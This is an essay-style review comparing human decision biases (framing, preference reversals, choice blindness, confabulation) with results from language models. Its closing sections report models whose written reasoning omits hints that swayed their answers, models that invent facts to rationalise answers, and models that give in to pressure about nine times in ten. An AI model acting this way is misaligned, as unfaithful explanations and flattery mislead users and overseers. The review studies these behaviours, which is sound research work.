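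The effect of loss wording also reversed between two versions of the problem in Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original problem Jev chose the sure option 100 per cent of the time under gain wording and 97 per cent under loss wording, but the probability it assigned to the gamble rose by 34 points under loss wording. In an adapted version, it always chose the sure option, and the probability of the gamble fell by 11 points under loss wording. Counting only Jev's choices would have hidden both shifts. The change of direction also suggests that Jev has no general attitude to losses, and that it may partly have been responding to the famous text of the original problem.

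None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The results differ so much between models only a year or so apart that they are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### Whether a framing effect is a mistake

So far, a change of choice has counted as an inconsistency. Some psychologists and philosophers think such a change can be reasonable, and their arguments could apply to models as well as people.

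Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different evidence, because the speaker's choice of words carries information. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full earlier, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from it. Similarly, a doctor who mentions an operation's failure rate may be hinting that the operation is a bad idea.

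This defence also applies to models, because they learn from text whose writers chose their words for reasons. A model that predicts text well should learn what those choices usually signal. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) makes the related point that GPT-3.5 presumably feels no aversion to losses, so if it shows framing effects anyway, patterns in language may be enough to produce them, and may partly drive them in people too.

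The defence works particularly well for an experiment in Wang and Zhang's *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026). They asked 82 models to vote for A or B in a game in which A-voters always survive and B-voters die if too few others vote for B. B made up 4.3 per cent of answers when the prompt stressed that A was safe, and 68.8 per cent when it stressed that everyone would survive if most people chose B. Wang and Zhang treat the prompts as equivalent, but a voter who also wants to save the others has to guess how they will vote. If they are all reading the same cooperative wording, more of them will probably choose B, so voting for B is less risky than under the other wording.

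A simple test of this defence would be to tell the chooser that a coin toss decided the wording, which removes any hint, and see whether the effect disappears. None of the model studies above did this. Zhang and colleagues came closest by adding an instruction to base advice on the underlying probabilities, which reduced changes of advice from 34.2 to 22.8 per cent. If the models had merely been taking the wording as a hint, we might expect a larger drop.

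David Mandel defends these choices on the grounds that people often read "200 people will be saved" as "*at least* 200 will be saved", just as someone who says she has two tickets to sell may have three. On that reading, programme A saves at least 200 people, while programme C, under which at least 400 die, saves at most 200. Choosing A in one version and D in the other is then sensible. Mandel found that the effect disappeared when he inserted "exactly", though Valerie Reyna and her colleagues found that it persisted after similar clarifications.

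Adding "exactly" to a model's prompt would be an easy test. Zhang and colleagues tried something related by stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure. Changes of advice fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, about the rate at which the models' advice changed when the wording was identical. This fits the idea that each original description left something open. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that words like "failure" make the answer less favourable and words like "success" offset the effect. The idea that the descriptions left something open explains Llama 4 Maverick's results less well. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, it tended to open the benefits card and the worst-case card, which together describe what each option keeps and loses, but it still had a gap of 32 points with four cards.

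José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that it can be rational to value an act differently under two descriptions, even when you know they describe the same act. His example is Agamemnon, who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. He can see the killing as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child, and each description gives him a real reason. Kühberger replies that this is hard to extend to a project described as having either a 70 per cent chance of success or a 30 per cent chance of failure, because neither description supplies a reason that the other lacks. The reply seems right, and it applies to models too. Agamemnon also has both descriptions in mind and feels torn between them, while a model that reads only one version in each conversation faces no such conflict.

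### Shared, larger, absent and reversed effects

The parity reply works where people and models shift by similar amounts in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap of 27 points made it about as sensitive to wording as the average person in the replications. Anyone who cites this gap to deny that the model has goals would have to deny that most people have goals as well.

Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 79 points is a harder case, because the average person switches much less often. But some people presumably switch every time, and nobody thinks they lack goals. The critic needs to explain why a large framing effect matters when a small one does not. The critic could answer that as the effect grows, the wording controls more of the behaviour and the outcome controls less. This would be a good answer if the outcomes differed, but in the disease problem both programmes save 200 people on average.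 A chooser whose only goal is to save as many people as possible has no reason to favour either, so the wording can decide the choice without hindering that goal.

When a reasoning model makes the same choice under gain and loss wording, there is no need to defend it by saying that humans are inconsistent too, because its preferences haven't shifted. But consistency alone is little evidence of a goal, since a program that chooses between sentences alphabetically is also consistent.

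If Kraishan's finding of a reversed effect holds up, it would rule out the claim that models simply inherit human biases from human text. It would not make models any less capable of having goals, because the charge of inconsistency depends on how far irrelevant wording moves a choice, and a shift of two steps on a rating scale is equally large in either direction.

A more informative experiment would make one programme clearly better. Researchers could raise the gamble's chance of success from one-third and record the chance at which a model switches to it under each wording. Like the efficiency index for shoppers, this would measure how much the model gives up by being inconsistent. If it switches at 35 per cent under one wording and 40 per cent under the other, it is plainly responding to the number of lives saved. If it still takes the sure 200 when the gamble would save 500 on average,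 either it strongly favours certainty or the wording is determining its choice. Researchers could tell which by checking its choice under the other wording.

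## Preferences formed by the way they are elicited

A framing experiment describes the same options in different words. Psychologists can also keep the description the same and change only how people answer, for instance by asking them to price each option instead of choosing one. People may then rank the same two options in opposite orders, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

### A likely small win and an unlikely large one

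Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

- The likely bet has a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The likely bet pays $0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95$ dollars on average, and the long shot pays $0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the likely bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they asked more for the likely bet only 6 per cent of the time.

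Random mistakes would not produce such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which people have one ranking but make mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. No parameter values fitted the data, and in the model's closest fit the two kinds of reversal would be equally common.

Carelessness doesn't explain it either. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and two chances to revise each answer. Eleven still chose the likely bet but priced the long shot higher at least once. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the likely bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, yet asked 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot. His choices and prices each ranked the bets consistently, but in opposite orders, and he said he was satisfied with both.

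The researchers think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The likely bet needs almost no adjustment from $4, while the long shot needs a large one from $16. When people choose between the bets, they can compare the chances directly. One participant said the long shot's worth to him changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

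Experimenters tried to talk eleven students out of their preference reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how a money pump could drain their points, and two refused to change. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same kind of reversal among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

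### Where the inconsistency comes from

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect in 1979 because it threatened the economic theory of choice. They paid real money and designed their experiments to rule out explanations such as confusion and lack of motivation. The reversals persisted and seemed more common when money was at stake, although economists have since questioned the measure behind the finding about money.

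Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way in 1990 to tell whether the choices or the prices caused the inconsistency. Suppose a woman chooses the likely bet over the long shot but prices the likely bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. The researchers let her choose between each bet and a certain $4. Her prices imply that she should take the long shot over the $4, and the $4 over the likely bet. If she does, her choices are circular. If she takes the $4 over the long shot instead, her choices are consistent and she priced the long shot too high.

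The main cause was overpricing of the long shot, and circular preferences accounted for few of the reversals. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) summarises the explanation that people give payoffs more weight when they set prices than when they choose. Most people who reverse their preferences therefore make choices that fit a consistent ranking, and anyone trying to extract money from them has to get them to trade at their stated prices. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found the same pattern with delayed payments, where people tend to choose a smaller payment that comes sooner but put a higher value on a larger one that comes later.

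People may even hold the same underlying values whichever way they are asked. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) could explain some of their results by supposing that people add probability and value when they rate how attractive a gamble is, but multiply them when they set a price. This difference could reverse a ranking. If we ignore the losses and count each prize as a fraction of $20, the likely bet scores 0.99 for probability and 0.2 for its prize, and the long shot scores 0.33 and 0.8. Adding ranks the likely bet higher (1.19 against 1.13), while multiplying ranks the long shot higher (0.26 against 0.20).

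### Constructed and discovered preferences

Slovic went further, arguing that people often have no existing ranking, so they construct a preference when asked, and how the question is asked influences the preference they construct. If so, it is wrong to treat either the woman's choice or her price as her true preference and the other as an error. The thesis is most plausible for unfamiliar options, whereas people don't need to construct a preference for $10 over $5.

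In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether an arbitrary number could influence how much people value things. They asked students whether they would buy products such as wine and computer accessories at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were above the median offered 57 to 107 per cent more, depending on the product, than those whose digits were below it. Yet nearly all the students valued the better wine above the ordinary one. In another experiment, an arbitrary first price changed how much people demanded for listening to an unpleasant noise, but they still demanded more for longer noises. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the starting level is arbitrary but valuations then respond sensibly to quality and quantity.

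The evidence that valuations are arbitrary has held up less well than the evidence that they are coherent. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of random anchors on what people would pay for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and got a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. An irrelevant number can probably change how people value something, but by less than the original experiments suggested.

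Plott came to think that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. On his view, inexperienced people respond impulsively, and their behaviour becomes more consistent as they make the same decision repeatedly and see the results. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) provides some of the best evidence. Participants showed the usual reversals in the first round of an auction, but by the fifth round reversals in the usual direction were no more common than reversals in the opposite direction. This did not happen by the fifth round when people repeated a pricing task individually rather than in an auction, so repetition alone was not enough.

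List gave people at a sports-card show one of two souvenirs and offered to swap it for the other. Inexperienced collectors mostly kept the one they were given, while dealers swapped nearly half the time, as one would expect if it made no difference which souvenir they got first.

These results show that experience can remove an inconsistency, but not that people had a hidden preference all along. Bidders in a repeated auction see the going price and may move towards it. Economists have also found that some pricing methods produce fewer reversals even though people make more errors when using them, so agreement between prices and choices does not prove deeper rationality. Probably people discover some preferences through experience and form others only when asked. A dealer who has traded thousands of cards may know what a card is worth to her, while a student pricing a strange bet has no existing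 preference to discover.

### Choosing and pricing in language models

A LessWrong post, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, describes a direct test on four models from 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models chose between the bets in 28 pairs and, in separate conversations, named a selling price for each bet. If a model chooses the likely bet with frequency $c$ and prices it higher with frequency $v$, its rate of inconsistency is

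$$c(1-v) + (1-c)v$$

If a model chooses the likely bet 80 per cent of the time but prices it higher only 35 per cent of the time, and the two responses are independent, they favour different bets at a rate of $0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.59$.

The table compares the average rates for the models with the rates in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, in per cent.

| Chooser | Chose likely bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced likely bet higher | Total |
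|---|---|---|---|
| People, imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5 | 3.1 | 45.6 |
| People, imaginary bets, buying prices | 27.1 | 12.7 | 39.8 |
| People, real bets, selling prices | 32.1 | 4.8 | 36.9 |
| Models, least reasoning | 38.9 | 9.5 | 48.4 |
| Models, most reasoning | 25.4 | 5.3 | 30.7 |

The evidence here supports the parity reply. The models made the same kind of reversal about as often as people, and with the most reasoning they made it less often than students playing for money. The comparison is rough because the bets were different, and because the human figures compare answers from the same person while the models' figures compare separate conversations. A model that answered at random would also score 50 per cent. But according to the post's calculations, even the most favourable matching of answers would leave at least 34.2 percentage points of inconsistency with the least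 reasoning and 27.1 with the most.

The models were rarely inconsistent when one bet was plainly better than the other. They reversed their preferences mainly when they had to trade a better chance of winning against a bigger prize. Like people, they may weigh prizes more heavily when pricing a bet than when choosing between bets, or they may have learned the pattern from the many published examples of it. Testing them on unusual gambles would help distinguish these explanations. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that models' answers on preference tasks become more human-like as models grow larger or more advanced, so the reversals may not disappear soon.

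Older models can show a much cruder mismatch. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026), models advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times for a household earning $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. When the researchers asked for the most a household earning $100,000 should pay, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The researchers did not swap the order of the options, so the model may simply have had a habit of answering yes. In that case, its voting advice is very weak evidence of what it would recommend paying.

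### How answer formats change measured values

The MIT experiments behind Stephen Casper's remarks also varied how models had to answer. In the survey part, Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Every model's answers changed significantly when the researchers reversed the order of the options or had the model reply with a number instead of an option's text.

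Another part of the study used job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o rewrote letters into pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Having models compare the two letters directly, rather than rate each separately, made a clear difference on three of the six dimensions, with an effect of at most 0.168 on the study's measure. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales had effects below 0.09. Asking models to explain their reasoning before rating also made a clear difference on three dimensions, but with effects of up to 0.770.

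Asking for an explanation has the largest effect of these, but it is also the least like a trivial change of format. A model that reasons first can take more into account, and Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made a model's choices more coherent. If a person changes her mind after thinking about a question, that doesn't show that she had no values.

Khan and colleagues chose these changes because survey researchers make similar ones, which are known to affect people's answers. But they didn't give the altered versions to people. For a human comparison, they used the spread of answers between countries, which doesn't measure how much one person's answers change with the format. The study is therefore good evidence that models' measured values depend on the format, but it cannot show that they depend on it more than people's do.

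Its other tests give mixed support to the parity reply. Grouping countries by one or two cultural dimensions poorly predicted how they would group on all six, both in real survey data and when models answered on the countries' behalf. Models were bad at answering like people from a particular country. With a standard prompt, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other, and an optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. This is a real difference from people, but a system with goals of its own could also be bad at imitating them.

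#### Leaving out the neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o forced choices, and its answers suggested that it values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also re-examined this result. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries tested.

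The neutral answer may be GPT-4o's real view, in which case the forced choice created the ranking. Or the forced choice may have revealed a weak leaning that the neutral option masked, just as voters who tell a pollster "don't know" often lean one way when pressed. Together, the two results suggest that any leaning is too weak to show when the model has another option. They are a good reason not to say that GPT-4o is committed to valuing lives unequally, but they have little bearing on whether it has other kinds of goals.

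Khan and colleagues conclude that models' outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". Slovic says something similar about people, but he did not conclude from it that people want nothing.

#### Short answers, long answers and task choices

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared models' short answers to everyday moral dilemmas with longer answers that set out 5, 10 or 20 arguments. They inferred a model's values from the action it chose in the short answers and from the arguments it put first in the long ones. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated in five small models, and training the models to follow instructions and human preferences improved the match only modestly.

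Some of this mismatch probably comes from the measurements. When the researchers repeatedly sampled a model's long answers to the same dilemma, the answers did not fully agree. Two noisy measures cannot correlate strongly even if they reflect the same values. The order of someone's arguments may also be a poor guide to what would decide her choice. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger ones.

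In another experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs drawn from 12 tasks, which included designing a water filter, planning a pandemic and doing nothing. The models answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced them to pick one. The format often affected how strongly they favoured or avoided a task, but it never changed whether either model ranked a task above or below doing nothing. Some of the difference in strength arose because the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when answering in free text.

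### Whether the order survives when the numbers drift

Coherent arbitrariness suggests that people's relative valuations are more stable than their absolute ones. Similarly, when Mellers and colleagues changed which other gambles people saw, the numbers people gave changed, but the order of the gambles hardly did. The order did change when people had to respond differently.

The numbers that language models give change with the way they are asked. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o high or low figures as hints, and the answers moved in the direction of the hint in 151 of 162 comparisons. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that low and high anchors both had the expected effect on 85 per cent of items for one Llama model, but on 58 per cent for its instruction-tuned version. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra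 for a View?* (2026), the amounts that models were willing to pay varied with the wording, the currency and the order of the options. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) found that the payments models would accept for an inconvenience changed most when the prompt was not in English.

In the water study, the newest models' answers changed in the expected directions, but their level of support is doubtful. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes less often as the tax rose, and they valued cleaner water more when it was close to home and when the household was richer. But the amounts they supported were about four and six times the human averages. Nobody knows the correct amount, so this doesn't prove that the models were wrong. Alexander and Kling also note that a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance, could pass the same tests.

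The way ratings are elicited can change how steeply they rise without changing their order. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. They fitted the ratings with a curve in which the strength of the feeling is proportional to $x^{\rho}$, where $x$ is the sum. When two of the models rated each sum in a separate conversation, $\rho$ was about 0.2, so winning ten times as much multiplied the rating by only about 1.6 ($10^{0.2}$). When the same models rated all the sums together, $\rho$ was above 0.85 and the factor was at least 7. Larger wins were rated better either way, but the two methods would give a researcher very different ideas of how much the models cared about money.

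Models' rankings of options sometimes change too. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) translated 18 dilemmas from Korean into English, and each of eight models changed its answer to between two and six of them. Choosing between bets and pricing them also produce opposite rankings. Rankings are much steadier when the method of asking stays the same. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking predicted 94.4 per cent of seven models' new choices on average. Models therefore resemble people in that the numbers they give shift easily, while their rankings tend to change when the kind of question changes and the options are close or hard to compare.

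### Whether a constructed preference is a preference

If a preference is a ranking that shows in choices or statements, it need not exist before anyone asks about it. A diner who has never thought about whether she wants the fish or the lamb may decide on the fish only when the waiter arrives. She then prefers the fish, so she turns down the lamb and complains if the waiter brings it anyway. If he had asked her to put a price on each dish instead, she might have priced the lamb higher, but that doesn't make her preference for the fish any less real.

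A critic could reply that the diner's preference counts because it lasts through the meal, whereas a model's answer often has no consequences. This is true of most of the experiments above, in which the conversation ended as soon as the model answered. Marks and Vollberg did compare models' ratings with their choices, and the ratings did not reliably explain the choices better than the sums of money did. Those ratings look more like answers to a question about feelings than preferences that guide action.

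Earlier answers can still shape later ones when a model can see them. In another version of the experiment, Marks and Vollberg showed the models their previous ratings. The curves became straighter on average, but separate runs of the same model produced quite different curves. This resembles coherent arbitrariness, in which an early answer is somewhat accidental and later answers follow from it.

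A better test would have a model choose the likely bet, name its prices, and then trade the bets in the same conversation. Most of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed an answer, but only after the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency. A model that noticed the inconsistency and adjusted its prices without prompting would be protecting its winnings, even if it began the conversation with no settled view about the bets.

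## Reasons invented after the choice

People can form both a preference and an explanation for it while someone is asking them about it. They confabulate when they sincerely give a reason that did not produce their choice. If people do this often, their accounts of their own motives are poor evidence of their goals, and the same doubt applies to a language model's explanations of its answers.

### Stockings and shovels

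Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but explained their choices by differences in quality. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it mattered, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare.

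The study may show less than this suggests. If the last pair a shopper handled felt softer because it came last, she is right that she chose it for its softness and wrong only about why it felt soft. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical readings of the study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. The stockings also did not differ, so the shoppers had no good reason for their choice, and we can't infer from their answers how often people invent reasons when real ones exist. Critics who reanalysed another of Nisbett's experiments found clear evidence that participants did know what had influenced them.

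Split-brain patients provide a clearer example. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to only the left half of one such patient's brain and a snowy scene to only the right half. He then pointed to matching pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half controlled his speech but had no information about the snow. He explained his choices by saying that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

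According to the medical publication NEJM, Gazzaniga attributes such stories to an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex that tries to make sense of things. The shovel was a good match for the snow, so the patient had done the task properly with both hands and was wrong only in his explanation.

### Swapped choices

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got ordinary people to give false explanations for their choices. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent remained undetected after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness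 in Adolescents and Children*. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness". Some participants explained their choice by praising features that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. One was that governments should not be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a hidden slip of paper had peeled away, which reversed the meaning of some statements but left the ratings unchanged. People noticed about 41 per cent of these reversals at once, usually assuming that they had misread something. They missed 31 per cent of the reversals even among statements they had rated 1 or 9. Just over half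 of the participants argued unequivocally against their original view at least once, as judged by three raters who didn't know what that view was.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that an opinion isn't real if its holder will defend the opposite a few minutes later, because that would mean half of Swedes have no articulated views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. This is another form of the parity reply, which holds that a test most people fail is a poor test of whether someone has attitudes at all.

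The false answers can also affect later preferences. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered about seven of the 12 answers that each of 113 voters had given to a political survey. The voters corrected 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92 per cent of voters accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp. Their voting intentions then moved towards that score by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 2 points in a group whose answers the researchers did not alter.

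The paper's headline figure, that 48 per cent of these voters were open to changing sides, is too high. It includes 12 per cent who were undecided throughout and 6 per cent who went from undecided to decided. Ten per cent switched sides, and another 19 per cent went from supporting one side to being undecided. About half of the people who did not move cited their ideology or past votes, so an older commitment seems to have kept the false score from swaying them. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina.

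#### Choosing between AI responses

Companies train chat models partly on people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers make 20 such choices each. After four of each worker's choices, the next page showed the rejected response as the one the worker had selected. The workers did not report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

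In 42 cases the worker's written explanation drew on the substituted response, as one would expect if the worker had accepted it. In 69 cases it drew on the response the worker had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either. Only about a fifth of the swaps therefore produced a clear defence of the substitute. The workers may also have had weak preferences to begin with, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

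Wu also examined how unreliable choices could affect training. Developers use people's choices to train a reward model, a program that scores responses. Wu trained two reward models after reversing some of the choices. In one, reversing about 16 per cent halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. In the other, it took about 33 per cent. Reversing 20 per cent of choices lowered the first model's score on the usual accuracy test by only 2.5 percentage points. Reversals did the most harm when they affected close calls, which are also where choice blindness is most likely. However, Wu's workers had already made their choices when the swap happened, so the experiment does not show that people give the wrong label 91 per cent of the time.

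### How much people really miss

Some participants may notice a swap and politely say nothing. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this in the moral survey by setting no time limit, promising not to judge anyone's opinions, and asking increasingly pointed questions afterwards. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the face experiment showed the effect was real.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) gives the best evidence that people can notice a swap without reporting it. In a computerised version of the experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps,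 as pupils do when people are surprised. Nine of the ten participants who had never mentioned a swap said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

Eight of those ten said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were playing along insincerely, so they were not confabulating in the strict sense. This matters for the comparison with models, which may also go along with a false statement for the sake of the conversation.

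Grassi and colleagues cast doubt on choice blindness in general, but their second experiment gives that doubt less support. In it, 23 participants who saw black-and-white faces could later identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. They may have noticed some of the others and forgotten them, or they may have missed them. People also suspect a computer error more readily than a card trick. *Depolarizing American voters* found that people corrected 12 per cent of changes to a paper survey but 41 per cent in a less magical version. It suggests that people treat a form they have just filled in as strong evidence of what they think, which is usually sensible.

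| Study | What the researchers altered | Swaps reported at the time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Choices between AI responses | 9 |
| Johansson and colleagues | Choices between faces | 13 |
| Hall and colleagues | Political opinions | 22 |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions | 41 |
| Grassi and colleagues | Choices between photographs | 56 |
| Grassi and colleagues | Choices between faces, on a computer | 60 |

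People who miss a swap can still remember what they originally thought, though they don't always. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces out of ten and then showed them three ratings that were wrong by three points. Participants noticed about 41 per cent of the changes. After learning that some ratings were false, they gave an answer within one point of their original rating 84.5 per cent of the time and within one point of the false rating 9.5 per cent of the time. Those who had missed a change recalled their exact rating about as often as those who had noticed it. But *Self-delivered misinformation* reports that after undetected swaps, 68 per cent of remembered answers had moved towards the false one.

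### Written reasoning and the hints it omits

Language models, like the shoppers, can leave the real influence on an answer out of their explanations. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tried to bias GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in two ways. In one test, the right answer to every example question was option A. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. Both methods changed the models' answers, and the user's suggestion lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned what had biased it.

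*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports similar tests by Anthropic on newer models that reason at length before answering. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. These figures are low, but leaving out the hint is weaker evidence of confabulation than giving a false reason would be.

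Models also produce false reasons. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two reversed. Some models answered yes both times and adjusted their stated facts to fit. The rate of such rationalisation ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

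Unlike a shopper's explanation, a model's written reasoning comes before the answer and can help produce it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that when models had to work something out to use a hint, their written reasoning nearly always showed that they had used it. An observer can therefore trust the reasoning more when the task is too hard to do without it.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

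Wu also tried a version of choice blindness on fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. The next message calmly thanked it for preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1 to 33.0 per cent of the time.

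The models could reread their earlier explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false statement rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, one became less likely, and six detected it almost every time in both versions. Wu concludes that some models only match the statement against their earlier text, while others go back to the two responses. But unlike Wu's human participants, the models could still see a record of their choice, so any model that accepted the false statement was contradicting a visible record.

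Models and people differ more deeply in how they remember a choice. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When later asked what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the text did state a secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. A person who silently picks a number usually remembers it, but these models had made no choice to remember until they wrote one down. They then kept to it in about 99 per cent of continuations.

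Seeing its earlier answer can make a model too reluctant to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then told it that another model disagreed. It changed its answer 39 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 85 per cent when it could not. The model wasn't merely copying the answer it saw, because when the researchers planted a wrong answer as its own in an easier task, picking the even number from a pair, it switched away from that answer 74.5 per cent of the time. This task, unlike choosing which of two faces one prefers, has an answer the model can check.

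Open pressure had a much larger effect than calm misattribution in Wu's experiment. The pressuring message correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that Wu tested properly, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. Most of these models had just rejected a false account of their choice, so they gave in because of the disagreement, not because they had lost track of what they chose.

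Wu did not test people under the same pressure, but people also yield. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewers talked most of their students into changing inconsistent answers about bets, though they used arguments and not just disagreement. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people agreed with a group's plainly wrong judgement about the length of a line roughly a third of the time. Neither experiment is a close match, but it would be surprising if nine people in ten abandoned a choice because one stranger told them to reconsider. These models therefore probably yield to pressure more readily than people do.

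### Limited access to internal states

Some research suggests that models have a little knowledge of their own workings. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict how they would respond in imagined situations. On simple tasks, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that it used information the second model lacked. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks.

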